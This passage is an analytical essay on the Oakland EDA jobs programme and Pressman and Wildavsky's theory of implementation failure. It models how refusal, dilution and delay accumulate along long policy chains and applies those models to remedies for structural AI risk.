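# How long chains of policy action fail, and what this means for structural AI risk

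## The Oakland jobs programme and the idea of an implementation gap

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a new agency in the US Department of Commerce, set aside about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, to create jobs for the city's unemployed, especially minority workers. Most of the money was for a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. Congress had already appropriated the funds, and no group had organised against the programme, but four and a half years later only part of it existed. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky (1984) followed the programme from one agreement to the next to find out why. They concluded that the trouble was the number of agreements it needed, and this made Oakland the standard case in the study of how policies fail after governments adopt them.

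Both men were political scientists at Berkeley who knew the city well. Their book was one of at least six to come out of the Oakland Project, a research partnership with the city. NASA, the Urban Institute and the federal housing department funded the project, according to *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*. The book's subtitle describes the two men as "sympathetic observers", and they did not object to the programme's aims.

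### Who had to agree to what

Oakland was an unusual place for EDA to begin. Congress had modelled the agency's 1965 statute on an earlier programme for depressed and mostly rural areas, and eligibility depended on average unemployment across a whole city. *The Rise of Maritime Containerization in the Port of Oakland* (Rosenstein, 2000) explains that most big cities had poor districts but failed this test. Oakland passed because its unemployment was twice the national rate. There was also a fear of riots in the city. After the Watts riots in Los Angeles in 1965, experts President Johnson sent to survey other cities picked Oakland as one of the most likely to be next.

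The Port of Oakland, a public body, already had plans for a $10 million container ship terminal at 7th Street, including access roads. It would build the terminal on land made by filling part of the bay with spoil from the region's new rail tunnels. It also planned a $10 million hangar to lease to World Airways, an expanding airline, and a $2 million extension of an industrial park near the airport. When California's governor, Oakland's mayor and the head of EDA announced the grant on 29 April 1966, the port's projects were forecast to create 2,200 jobs. Later accounts usually give the target as 3,000.

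None of this could go ahead with EDA's approval alone. The partial list below gives an idea of how many parties had a say.

| Actor | What the programme needed it to agree to |
|---|---|
| White House staff | The release of a large federal grant |
| EDA | The grant itself, the quality of the landfill, the site of the works, the contract with architects and engineers, World Airways' hiring plan, any extra cost |
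| Port of Oakland | EDA's conditions on design, spending and hiring |
| World Airways | A lease on the hangar, a plan for hiring the unemployed, a part in training them |
| US Department of Labor; US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare; California's employment department | The training programme |
| Bay Area Rapid Transit District | Enclosing and filling the site |
| Matson Navigation Company | A lease as the terminal's first tenant |
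| Federal Maritime Commission | Leases for Japanese shipping lines at the terminal |

Several of these actors had to agree more than once. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and 70 clearances. A clearance is one actor's agreement, without which a programme cannot go on, and a decision point is a moment when the programme needs one or more clearances. The average decision point in Oakland therefore needed two or three clearances. The book's best-known argument is arithmetical: a programme that needs seventy agreements can be unlikely to go through even if each agreement is likely.

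Many of Oakland's unemployed lacked the skills for work on aircraft, so a hangar without training would have done little for them. The training programme needed the consent of the airline, EDA, two other federal departments and the state. After nearly two years of reviews and negotiations, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare turned the plan down in 1968. That one refusal meant the training never took place, whatever the others had said.

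A policy chain is the sequence of decisions and actions by different actors that leads from a proposal to its intended effect, and a link is one step in it. Some links are clearances and others are work, such as dredging a channel or teaching a class. The implementation gap is the difference between what a government adopted a policy to do and what people do or achieve under it. In Oakland the gap involved both construction and jobs, and the two did not progress together. The terminal was 78 percent complete in December 1970, but nobody has settled how many jobs the programme created.

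The length of the chain depends on where one starts counting. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) dates implementation from the point where a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds, and quotes Pressman and Wildavsky in support: "You can't finish what you haven't started." Their seventy clearances therefore leave out the steps needed to get the 1965 act through Congress. A policy that is still a proposal faces a longer chain than the Oakland count suggests.

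### Why supporters held it up

The people who delayed the programme were largely in favour of it. It did have critics, some of whom complained that a bigger port and a busier World Airways would help the Vietnam war effort more than the poor, but no step needed their approval.

The White House wanted jobs in Oakland, but towards the end of March 1966 its staff quietly froze all large federal grants until they had a plan to counter the inflation caused by war spending. The freeze held up the Oakland grant, though it had nothing to do with Oakland. Rosenstein takes the episode from the memoir of Amory Bradford, EDA's special representative in the city. The freeze delayed the jobs programme by only about a month, but the programme still needed another sixty-odd clearances.

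EDA had set up a special task force for Oakland, made up mostly of young staff members, solely to speed up the programme. EDA's headquarters staff in Washington also had projects across the rest of the country and apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency, according to Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*. Miernyk, an economist, found no evidence that the task force had sped anything up.

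Legal duties did more damage. EDA had to answer for how the port spent federal money, which gave it a say over the engineering. In the summer of 1966 one of its consultants objected that the fill from the rail tunnels contained too much debris, and all work stopped until late January 1967. The port then applied to move the EDA-funded works to another part of the site, and EDA approved the move on 12 April. Two days later the port sent in its agreement with the architects and engineers, which EDA approved on 25 June. The engineers started in the autumn, about a year and a half after the governor announced the grant at Oakland airport. No single step was scandalous. A public agency should ask what is going into the landfill, and ten weeks is not an extreme length of time to review an engineering contract.

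The people running the programme then began to leave. Eugene Foley, the head of EDA, had made Oakland a personal cause, and Bradford had run the negotiations locally. In Pressman and Wildavsky's account, both had left the agency by the end of 1966, and the task force lost its direct access to the agency's leadership. Private firms had the same trouble. Matson, the shipping line that signed up as the terminal's first tenant, took the lease because its president, Stanley Powell, planned to expand into trade with the Far East. The trade lost money, Powell resigned early in 1970, and by midsummer the new management had closed the service.

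Some of the parties may not have fully supported the programme, though. They all wanted the port to build things, but EDA wanted the building for the sake of the jobs, and Bradford noticed early on that Oakland's officials and businessmen were interested in growth "without much concern about whether this would actually reduce unemployment". World Airways wanted a hangar. It resisted any clause that would let EDA take money back if hiring fell short, and eventually agreed only to supply a hiring plan. When the port reported in 1968 that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected, EDA tried to use the extra money to obtain firmer promises. Early in 1969 the airline replaced its plan with one that promised fewer minority jobs, and EDA refused the money. The port did not award the contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971. Some of the apparent friction between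 allies was an ordinary conflict of interest, hidden by their agreement on construction.

### Structural AI risk

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. In one version of the argument about gradual disempowerment, firms replace their staff with AI because their competitors do, until the state draws most of its revenue from automated companies and little from wages. The state then has less reason to listen to the people who used to earn those wages. There would be no faulty product to recall and nobody to prosecute. Remedies tend to need legislatures, regulators, companies and sometimes rival states to act one after another, and many of them may well be sympathetic, as the actors in Oakland were.

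### Did the programme fail?

Accounts of the programme's results conflicted even before Pressman and Wildavsky published their verdict. According to LocalWiki's *Oakland's Not for Burning*, Bradford wrote the 1968 book of that title to promote the programme's success. But EDA reported in the same year that, as of October 1968, the programme had created ten jobs of the kind it had planned, none of them at the marine terminal.

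Two years later, in December 1970, EDA reported a much higher figure of about 1,000 new jobs at the terminal, some 350 of which had gone to minority workers. But these jobs were in the part of the terminal that EDA had not paid for. Matson had asked to leave the EDA-funded section in January 1967, admitting that it did not plan much new hiring. EDA argued that the port would never have gone ahead with the terminal without its grant.

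Rosenstein largely accepts the defence, arguing that signing the grant mattered more than the later transfer of money. There is some financial evidence for this. A recent $20 million bond for the airport had used up most of the port's credit, and according to the port's own history, the federal money spared it from going to the voters. But Matson was already running out of room across the estuary in Alameda and needed a new site anyway. Some of the 1,000 jobs probably just moved a short distance along the waterfront and so were not new to the area's workers.

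Oakland's mayor, John Reading, went further than EDA. After a favourable review of *Implementation* in the *New York Times*, Reading wrote to the paper "with both sorrow and indignation" to say that the port had recently reported more than 5,000 jobs as a result of the terminal and the industrial park, about 40 percent of them held by minorities. If that is correct, the most famous failure in the literature was only late, and the programme comfortably beat its original forecast. Neither source was neutral, since the port had received the grant and the mayor had helped to announce it. But the figure may still have been right, because it covered the industrial park as well as the terminal and was later than EDA's own count, made at the end of 1970, and container traffic at Oakland was growing quickly.

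Miernyk tried to decide between the two sides and could not. The government published regular employment figures only for the five-county San Francisco–Oakland labour market, which was too large for a few thousand jobs at the port to show up in the total. Unemployment across the area rose from 5.0 percent in 1965 to 5.7 percent in 1972. Figures for Oakland's own residents are not much help either. Unemployment among the city's men was 8 percent in 1960, 6.6 percent in 1966 and 7.8 percent in 1970. Over the same decade, the number of residents who worked in Oakland fell by about 30,000, to roughly half of all those with jobs. So even if the port were confirmed to have added 5,000 jobs, we would not know how many went to the people for whom Congress had voted the money.

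A container terminal was also a strange choice of project for creating jobs on the docks. A conventional cargo ship kept three teams of 26 longshoremen busy for more than a week, whereas eight men could often turn a container ship round in a single shift. The terminal worked very well as a port facility, and the completed scheme raised the port's capacity by 80 percent, but quicker clearances would not have made it a better source of dock work.

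Nobody on the mayor's side denied that the EDA section opened years behind the rest, or that the training programme collapsed. Oakland is good evidence that a well-funded and broadly popular programme can get stuck among its own supporters, but much weaker evidence that such a programme achieves nothing in the end.

### A theory fitted to its case

Nearly four decades after the book appeared, Laurence O'Toole, a leading scholar of public administration, reassessed it in a review essay, *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011). He grants that few books have a comparable standing in their field, but judges that its authors told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. He also calls their claim to have had almost no predecessors "dubious", because they ignored nearly all the existing literature on public administration.

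O'Toole is surely right about originality. Carl Friedrich had argued in 1940 that making a policy cannot be separated from carrying it out. *The Policy Implementation Process* takes its working definition of an implementation study from Williams, who published it in 1971. Two years later, Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that they had no previous literature to guide them. But who deserves credit has little bearing on whether Pressman and Wildavsky were correct.

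A more serious objection is that the theory came after the events it explains, and a case that suggests an explanation cannot also test it. Pressman and Wildavsky listed their seventy clearances when they already knew how things had gone, and another analyst could split some agreements, merge others and count fifty or a hundred. A long list from one troubled programme also doesn't show that successful programmes have short ones. Other explanations fit the same facts. Miernyk accepts much of the book's account but points out that EDA had picked "a very difficult target": many of the young unemployed had left school without basic skills, and an earlier federal scheme for them in Oakland had not done notably well either. Even a single agency with full authority might have failed there.

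Still, the case does contain something close to an accidental comparison. From early 1967 the 7th Street Terminal had one section funded by EDA and another, Matson's, built without EDA money. Work on Matson's section began that April, and the port dedicated the new terminal seventeen months later, in September 1968. The EDA section took until May 1971. Both sections had the same port authority and the same harbour, and Rosenstein blames the difference on the extra layer of federal bureaucracy. The match is far from perfect, since Matson's section had a tenant with a twenty-year lease waiting to move in, which gave the port a reason to build faster. But that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of two years and eight months.

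## How refusal, dilution and delay add up along a chain

The Oakland programme suffered from refusal, dilution and delay. A federal department refused the training plan outright, World Airways' hiring promises shrank during negotiations, and the part of the terminal that EDA paid for opened years late. All three problems get worse as a chain gets longer, but they add up differently and at different rates.

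### Refusal

Suppose a programme needs two clearances and each actor has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that both agree is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. With a third actor it falls to 0.73. If there are n clearances, each with the same chance p, the chance of getting all of them is

P = pⁿ

This is the multiplicative model, and it is the basis of Pressman and Wildavsky's argument about Oakland. For seventy clearances it gives these results.

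| Chance that each actor agrees (p) | Chance that all 70 agree | Number of clearances that brings the odds below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 (1 in 6 million) | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.00063 (1 in 1,600) | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.0276 (1 in 36) | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 (about 1 in 2) | 69 |

Pressman and Wildavsky printed a table of this kind on page 107 of their book. Elinor Bowen, who later criticized the model, noted that the table's figures differ slightly from her own.

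The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5 for n, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. At p = 0.95, n is 13.5, so the chance of passing every clearance falls below one half at the fourteenth. Dividing 0.7 by the chance of refusal gives a quick estimate of n, which is 14 clearances for a 5 percent chance and 70 for a 1 percent chance.

For a chain of seventy clearances to have an even chance of success, each actor has to agree 99.01 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 90 percent requires each to agree 99.85 percent of the time, a difference in goodwill that few people could detect in a negotiation.

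Real actors differ in how willing they are to agree, so the exact chance of success is the product of their separate chances. Using the average instead often changes the result only slightly. If half of the seventy actors were certain to agree and the other half agreed 90 percent of the time, the average would still be 0.95, and the chance of success would be 0.025 rather than the 0.028 that the average gives. The average is misleading when one actor is a determined opponent, because the chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least willing actor is to agree.

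The choice of n needs more care, because the Oakland total depends on who does the counting. At p = 0.95, a count of fifty would give a 0.077 chance of success and a count of a hundred would give 0.006 for the same events. The mistake is changing n without adjusting p. Merging two agreements into one makes an agreement that is harder to get, with a chance of 0.95², or about 0.90. If one groups Oakland's seventy clearances into its thirty decision points and adjusts p to match, each decision point has a chance of about 0.887 and the overall chance of success stays the same.

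The formula is correct only under five conditions:

- Every clearance is necessary, so nobody can go round an actor that refuses or get the same permission somewhere else.
- The clearances have independence, meaning that the result at one does not change the odds at another.
- Each answer is a plain yes or no.
- The programme needs all the clearances, and sixty-nine out of seventy counts as failure.
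- The order in which the actors decide makes no difference.

Oakland did not meet all of these conditions. The port built its terminal despite the loss of the training plan, so part of the programme could go ahead without that clearance. World Airways gave neither a yes nor a no on hiring. The four values of p in the table are also illustrations, and Ernest Alexander, another critic, later objected that they had no empirical basis.

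The chance of success can depend heavily on whether actors decide independently. Suppose seventy actors each agree 99 percent of the time. If they all follow the same leader, they agree or refuse together, and the chance of success is 0.99. If no two of them ever refuse in the same case, each actor's refusals block a different 1 percent of cases, and the chance is only 0.30. The multiplicative model, which assumes independence, gives 0.495, between these extremes. So even someone who knew exactly how willing each actor was could not work out the programme's odds without also knowing how the actors' decisions depend on one another.

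This makes the formula a poor forecasting tool. It does show that having everyone involved in favour is weak evidence that a long programme will go through, since a drop in support from 99 to 95 percent turns an even chance of success into a small one.

### Dilution

Many actors agree to a programme only after changing it. Dilution is the loss of a policy's content as each actor carries out only part of what it receives. If every level carries out a fraction a of what reaches it, the fraction left after n levels is aⁿ.

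Dilution compounds in the same way as refusal, but the outcome is different. If a programme needs seven clearances, each with a 90 percent chance of being granted (p = 0.9), it has a 48 percent chance of going through whole. If it passes through seven levels that each keep 90 percent of the content they receive (a = 0.9), it is certain to go through, but with 48 percent of its original content.

The idea goes back to three writers of the 1960s who studied large organisations, not policies that pass between them. Gordon Tullock, a pioneer of public choice (the use of economics to analyse political behaviour), had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) he compared an agency to the game of "whispering down the lane", in which each player whispers a message to the next. In the passage Econlib quotes, he says the error would "increase exponentially"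 with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

If each level keeps a fixed fraction, though, the surviving content shrinks exponentially. Each level removes less than the one before, because there is less left to lose. At a = 0.9, the first level removes ten percent of the original and the tenth removes less than four percent. Tullock's point about complexity seems just as important for policy. An order to file a report every January can pass through many levels intact, but an order to keep people in meaningful control of AI systems needs interpreting at every level, and each interpretation can lose some of it.

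Distortion in Tullock's game doesn't require bad faith. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, gave officials a motive to distort orders. They interpret orders to suit themselves, their sections or the policies they hold sacred, and under many common conditions these distortions build up from level to level instead of correcting themselves. In a tall enough hierarchy, the actions of the most junior officials may have little to do with the goals of those at the top. Downs published the theory at full length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

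However, some of Downs's own categories fit awkwardly with a fixed a. He distinguished "conservers", who want security and an easy life, from "zealots", who are devoted to a particular policy. A conserver will probably do as little as the order allows. A zealot who favours the programme may do more than the order asked, and restore some of what an earlier level removed.

The formula comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who in 1967 was trying to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and he assumed that losses of control accumulate down the hierarchy and are never offset. As evidence he cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had studied how stories and pictures change as they pass from person to person. In one series, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying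 the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

Williamson combined this loss with the number of people a manager can supervise. If each manager has five subordinates, one more layer multiplies the workforce at the bottom by five but, with a = 0.9, multiplies useful output by only 4.5. The firm also has to pay the extra managers, and beyond some number of layers growth costs more than it brings in.

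A policy chain probably loses more at each level than a firm does, because a legislature, unlike a manager, cannot promote or dismiss the people who must carry out its decisions. A company that must obey a law may also have good commercial reasons to read it narrowly.

A hypothetical law is meant to keep people in charge of important decisions that companies would otherwise hand over to AI. The legislature passes it but exempts small firms. The regulator is short of staff and applies it only to a list of decisions. A standards body then defines human review as the signature of someone who has seen the AI's recommendation. A company gives the job to one employee, who has several hundred cases a day and signs nearly all of them without reading beyond the recommendation. None of these five actors refused, and the company could truthfully report that it complied. But if each actor kept 70 percent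 of the protection it received, only 17 percent of the intended protection would be left.

Top officials may not learn how much of an order was lost on the way down. Reports travel up through the same levels, and Downs expected top officials to receive an overly optimistic picture that reflected their own hopes. With five levels and a = 0.9, about 59 percent of the order reaches the bottom, and if reports suffer the same loss, about 59 percent of the truth reaches the top. Downs therefore defended duplicate channels of information, which look wasteful but let senior officials check how much the official channels distort information.

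A single percentage is a crude measure of what a policy has lost. A law may lose all its effect when its enforcement clause is removed, even if 95 percent of the words remain. Other clauses could be removed without anyone missing them.

Some departures from an order also improve on it. Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction* gives an example from the American occupation of Iraq. Paul Bremer, who ran the civil administration from 2003, dismissed thousands of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from government and military posts and banned them from returning. Some commanders, including Major General David Petraeus, defied the order and set up employment programmes for them. Coyne argues that the order was the mistake, because it threw away local knowledge of how to run the country and strengthened the insurgency. Petraeus was a poor subordinate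 by Williamson's measure, although his defiance arguably left Iraq better off.

Supporters of a programme often accept dilution to avoid refusal, and one can calculate when this is worthwhile. Suppose ten actors must agree. If supporters insist on the full text, each actor has a 0.80 chance of agreeing, and the programme has an 11 percent chance of getting through. If they let each actor cut a tenth of what remains, and this raises each actor's chance of agreeing to 0.98, the programme has an 82 percent chance of getting through with 35 percent of its content. On average, the compromise delivers 28 percent of the original programme, compared with 11 percent when supporters insist on the full text.

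That comparison treats a third of a policy as worth a third of the whole. This may be about right for a cash benefit. But if companies can avoid a rule through any remaining gap, 35 percent of the content might achieve nothing, in which case the 11 percent chance of a complete rule would be better. Much of the argument over whether to compromise on a bill is about which case applies.

### Delay

Pressman and Wildavsky explained delay by whether each actor is for or against the programme, how strongly it feels, and what resources it can use to affect the outcome. Boulay (1981), in *Local Implementation of Public Policy*, identified much the same elements in their model, but described the first as the degree to which negative attitudes to the programme are present.

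These properties work in combination. An opponent with strong feelings and a good legal department can hold up a programme until it wins concessions. A mild supporter with too few staff may take just as long because other work comes first, as it did for EDA's headquarters in Washington. Resources can therefore shorten or lengthen a delay, depending on which side has them.

Even short delays add up to a long one when they come one after another. Seventy clearances that average three weeks and two days each, with no overlap, take about four and a half years.

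Even if we know why a link is slow, we need a rate to tell whether the chain will finish by a given date. Suppose a chain has twelve links, and work on each can begin only when the previous one is complete. In any month, the current link has a 0.25 chance of going through. If it fails, the people behind the programme try again every month until it goes through. Trying again for a clearance after a refusal is called persistence. Each link takes four months on average, so the chain takes an average of 48 months.

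What is the chance of finishing within 36 months? Imagine rolling a four-sided die once a month and moving forward one link every time it lands on a one. The chain finishes in time if 36 rolls produce at least twelve ones. For a chain of n links, a deadline of T months and a monthly chance q, the probability is

P = Σ C(T, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = n to k = T

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k months out of T. With q = 0.25 and T = 36, chains of different lengths have these chances.

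| Links | Average time to finish | Chance of finishing within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 0.997 |
| 6 | 24 months | 0.92 |
| 9 | 36 months | 0.56 |
| 12 | 48 months | 0.17 |
| 15 | 60 months | 0.02 |

Halving the chain from twelve links to six raises the chance of meeting the deadline from about 0.17 to about 0.92. The benefit of removing links depends heavily on the chain's starting length. Removing three links saves a year on average whether the chain starts with twelve or six. But it adds forty percentage points to the twelve-link chain's chance of meeting the deadline and only eight to that of the six-link chain, which was already likely to meet it.

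Speeding up the links can help even more than removing half of them. If all twelve links stay but each has a 0.5 chance of going through each month, the average time is 24 months, the same as for six slow links, and the chance of finishing within 36 months is 0.99. The six slow links do worse on that measure because each is more likely to be stuck for a long time. A link with a monthly chance of 0.25 has a 3 percent chance of taking more than a year, and in a chain of twelve such links, the chance that at least one will is about one in three.

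Without a deadline, every chain in the table would eventually finish. This is the main difference from the multiplicative model, in which a single refusal ends the chain. Real chains face both delay and permanent refusal. Suppose each link also has a 5 percent chance of ending in permanent refusal, and each level carries out 95 percent of what it receives. The twelve-link chain then has a 9 percent chance of delivering anything within 36 months, and what it delivers will have 54 percent of its original content. For the six-link chain, the figures are 67 percent and 74 percent.

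The steady monthly chance is the weakest part of the calculation. Under this rule, an application that has waited ten months is no closer to a decision than one that arrived yesterday. Most offices don't work that way, since many have timetables and some have legal time limits. If every link took exactly four months, the six-link chain would always meet the 36-month deadline and the twelve-link chain never would. A common cause, meaning one event that makes several links or routes fail together, also makes a very long delay more likely than it is in the die calculation. For example, a change of government might halt work at three agencies in the same week.

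### Deadlines and the pace of AI

The Oakland terminal was still usable despite being late, but a late remedy for structural AI risk may lose its value, because the technology and the institutions around it will have changed since the remedy was drafted. Legislators can postpone a deadline they set themselves, as the EU has done with part of its AI Act, but they cannot postpone the next generation of AI models in the same way.

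The falling price of AI gives an idea of how fast the technology is changing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, the cost would fall about 2,200-fold in 36 months and more than 28,000-fold in the 48 months that the twelve-link chain takes on average.

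Suppose a government wanted to slow the replacement of staff by AI and proposed a tax that made an AI system as expensive as the employee it would replace. If the bill set the tax as a percentage of the system's price, the tax would be almost worthless by the time companies had to pay it, because the price would have fallen. A tax linked to wages would hold up better. The price of reaching a benchmark score does not directly measure structural harm. Companies also need time to reorganise their work, and some will be slow to do so even when the AI is nearly free. But the trend in prices is clear enough that a policy that must pass through a long chain should be designed to work at prices lower than any seen so far.

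The deadline for such a remedy is also unknown. Companies might come to depend on AI so heavily that a government could no longer reverse the change, and this could happen in one year or in ten. One simple way to include this uncertainty is to assume a 1 in 36 chance each month that the opportunity disappears for good. The average wait is still 36 months, but the deadline can now fall at any time.

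With a monthly chance of 0.25, the probability that a link goes through before the opportunity disappears is about 0.90. Because the odds are the same at every new link, the probability for the whole chain is 0.90 raised to the power of the number of links. This is Pressman and Wildavsky's formula with p = 0.90, even though every actor in this chain would eventually have said yes. The twelve-link chain now has a 27 percent chance of finishing in time, up from 17 percent, because the opportunity may last longer than three years. The six-link chain's chance drops from 92 percent to 52 percent.

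## Why many programmes succeed despite the multiplication

Governments do finish large programmes, which would almost never happen if seventy clearances behaved like seventy independent draws. Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older Americans, began in July 1966, about two months after the head of EDA announced the Oakland grant. It depended on thousands of hospitals choosing to take part. If just a thousand hospitals had each had a 99 percent chance of joining, the formula would give about a 1 in 23,000 chance that all of them joined. Medicare worked because it did not need every hospital, and a hospital that stayed out in July could join in September.

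In 1982 Elinor Bowen published an article on this conflict between programmes' predicted and actual success, which she called the Pressman–Wildavsky paradox. She kept the probability theory but changed the assumptions to include four things that people who run programmes do: they ask again after a refusal, settle several clearances at once, use early agreements to win later ones, and accept part of a programme when they can't get the whole. Each of these can greatly raise the odds of success.

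### Asking again

The original model treats every refusal as final. Suppose instead that supporters can ask each actor up to k times, and that the actor has the same chance p of agreeing each time. Supporters lose the clearance only if the actor refuses k times in a row, so their chance of getting it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.9, allowing two requests raises the chance of getting each clearance to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. The chance of getting all seventy clearances is then about 0.49, compared with 0.0006 when only one request is allowed for each.

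| Chance of agreement at each request | All 70 agree, up to two requests each | All 70 agree, up to three requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

A few repeat requests can greatly improve a programme's chances. If each of the seventy actors has a 0.9 chance of agreeing to a request, about seven will refuse the first time. Asking those seven once more raises the chance of getting all seventy clearances from 1 in 1,600 to almost even. Even if each actor decided by tossing a coin, supporters who could ask each one up to ten times would have a 0.93 chance of getting every clearance.

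But the formula holds only if a refusal does not affect the next answer. Someone who has just refused is usually less likely to agree than someone who has not yet been asked. If an actor agrees 90 percent of the time at first but only half the time after a refusal, two requests give a 0.95 chance at each clearance, and the chance for the whole chain falls from 0.49 to 0.028. Some objections are also too firm for any number of requests to overcome. If each actor has a 1 percent chance of holding one, the chain's chance of success cannot exceed 0.495.

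Whether persistence works therefore depends largely on why actors refuse. An agency that refuses because it has run out of money for the year may well agree the next year. The department that turned down Oakland's training plan would probably have rejected the same plan again a month later. Supporters could have changed the plan to suit the department, but that would have meant accepting dilution as well as persisting.

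Opponents can be persistent too. Companies can challenge a rule in court after a regulator has adopted it, and a new minister can withdraw a predecessor's consent. Suppose supporters can make two requests at each link, each with p = 0.9, but every clearance they win has a 5 percent chance of being reversed before the programme is complete. The chance of success at each link falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and the chance of success across all seventy links falls to 0.014. A milder reversal happened in Oakland, where World Airways replaced its hiring plan with a weaker one.

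Persistence also takes time. With unlimited persistence at every link, the twelve-link chain was certain to finish eventually, but it took four years on average. A supporter with a deadline has to account for delays as well as refusals.

### Packages and bandwagons

Settling several clearances in one negotiation is called packaging. In Bowen's example, supporters turn seventy clearances into twenty packages or into ten. At p = 0.9, this raises the chance of success from 0.0006 to 0.12 with twenty packages and to 0.35 with ten. If supporters can also make two requests for each package, the chance with twenty packages rises to 0.82.

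In these figures, a whole package has the same 0.9 chance of approval as a single clearance. That is generous, because a package contains more for people to object to. If seven officials negotiate a package together but otherwise behave as before, the chance that all seven agree is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Ten such packages have the same 0.0006 chance of success as the original seventy clearances. Packaging therefore improves the odds only if negotiating together makes the seven more likely to agree than they would be separately.

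There are good reasons to think that negotiating decisions together often makes agreement more likely. An agency that would lose a little from one part of a programme might refuse that part on its own, but accept it alongside another part from which it gains more. People in the same room can also discover that they object to different clauses and that one new sentence would satisfy all of them, whereas a document that goes from office to office may come back with contradictory demands.

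Trading can also go wrong. When EDA tied extra money for the Oakland hangar to firmer hiring promises, it got a weaker plan and the hangar was never built. Linking two issues gives each side something to withhold. A package also fails as a whole, so one determined opponent can block six agreements that would have passed separately.

In a bandwagon, the number of clearances stays the same, but success at one makes the next more likely. The calculation therefore uses conditional probability, the chance that an actor agrees given that the earlier actors have agreed. In Bowen's example, a programme that starts with a 0.8 chance at its first clearance has an overall chance of 0.136.

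In one simple model of a bandwagon, each success lowers the next actor's chance of refusing by a tenth, from 0.20 at the first clearance to 0.18 at the second, 0.162 at the third, and so on. The chance of passing all seventy clearances is then 0.12, compared with about 1 in 6 million if the chance of refusal stayed at 0.20.

Under this rule, the programme is most likely to fail early. It has only a 0.25 chance of passing the first ten clearances, but if it does, it has a 0.49 chance of passing the other sixty. This is a reason to approach the friendliest actors first, because someone who would refuse half the time if asked at the start would refuse only 17 percent of the time after ten others had agreed.

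Whether real officials behave like this depends on what an earlier agreement means to them. A legislator may join a bill because a respected colleague has signed it, and a small agency may not want to be the only one holding things up. But an engineer who has to certify a landfill should not care how many people have already approved it. The last actor may even become harder to satisfy, since it knows that everyone else has invested in the programme and would make concessions to save it. A prominent refusal can also give other doubters an excuse to leave.

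### Accepting part of a programme

Bowen's remaining amendment counts partial delivery as success. She split the seventy clearances into seven parts of ten, each of which could go ahead alone. If each clearance has probability p, a part succeeds with probability p¹⁰ and all seven fail with probability (1 − p¹⁰)⁷. The programme delivers something in every other case.

| Chance that each actor agrees | At least one part succeeds | Average number of parts that succeed | All seven succeed |
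|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.549 | 0.75 | 0.00000016 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 2.4 | 0.00063 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 4.2 | 0.028 |

Two figures in Bowen's table appear to be swapped at p = 0.8, where 0.451 is the chance that every part fails.

Splitting the programme does not raise the chance of getting all of it. The improvement comes entirely from counting a part as a success, which makes sense only if the parts are worth having separately. Seven new clinics in seven towns meet this condition, because patients in one town can use theirs whether or not the others open. By this measure the Oakland programme succeeded, because the port got the terminal it had wanted all along, even though the unemployed did not get their training.

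The same question arises with remedies for structural AI risk. A law might require companies to report how many jobs they have handed over to AI, and those figures would be useful even if the rest of the law failed. But a right to have a person reconsider an AI's decision would be of little use if the legislature refused to pay for anyone to hear the appeals.

Bowen also compared three ways of using twenty attempts at getting a clearance. Supporters could back one programme with twenty clearances and ask once at each. They could back two programmes with ten clearances each and hope that at least one went through. Or they could back one programme with ten clearances and save the other ten attempts for asking again. Bowen gave figures for p = 0.9, and the same calculation gives the figures for other values of p.

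| Use of the twenty attempts | p = 0.80 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme of twenty clearances, one request at each | 0.012 | 0.122 | 0.358 |
| Two programmes of ten clearances, one request at each | 0.203 | 0.576 | 0.839 |
| One programme of ten clearances, up to two requests at each | 0.665 | 0.904 | 0.975 |

Bowen advised concentrating on one small programme and persisting, though many people with twenty chances would spread them around. If twenty requests are split between two programmes that need ten clearances each, one refusal ends a programme and wastes its other nine requests, and the only second chance is the other programme. Using all twenty on one programme allows two requests at each clearance, so a second request can overcome a refusal without wasting the rest.

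The advice again assumes that a second request is as likely to succeed as the first. If actors who have refused once agree only half the time, the small programme's chance of success at p = 0.9 falls from 0.904 to 0.599, only slightly above the 0.576 for two programmes. Two programmes would also deliver more on average, 0.70 of a programme compared with 0.60, because sometimes both succeed. Bowen's recommendation works best where refusals are mostly accidents of timing or paperwork.

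### When actors share a climate

In a bandwagon, one actor's decision depends on another's. Actors can also move together without watching each other, because they all respond to the same election, recession or scandal. The freeze on federal grants in March 1966 was one such common cause, and it would have delayed many programmes besides Oakland's.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, worked through the mathematics of dependence for chains of AI agents that hand work to one another, and it applies just as well to chains of public agencies. Suppose someone knows the separate chance of success at each of n links, p₁ to pₙ, but not how the links depend on one another. The chance P that every link succeeds then lies within these limits:

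max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

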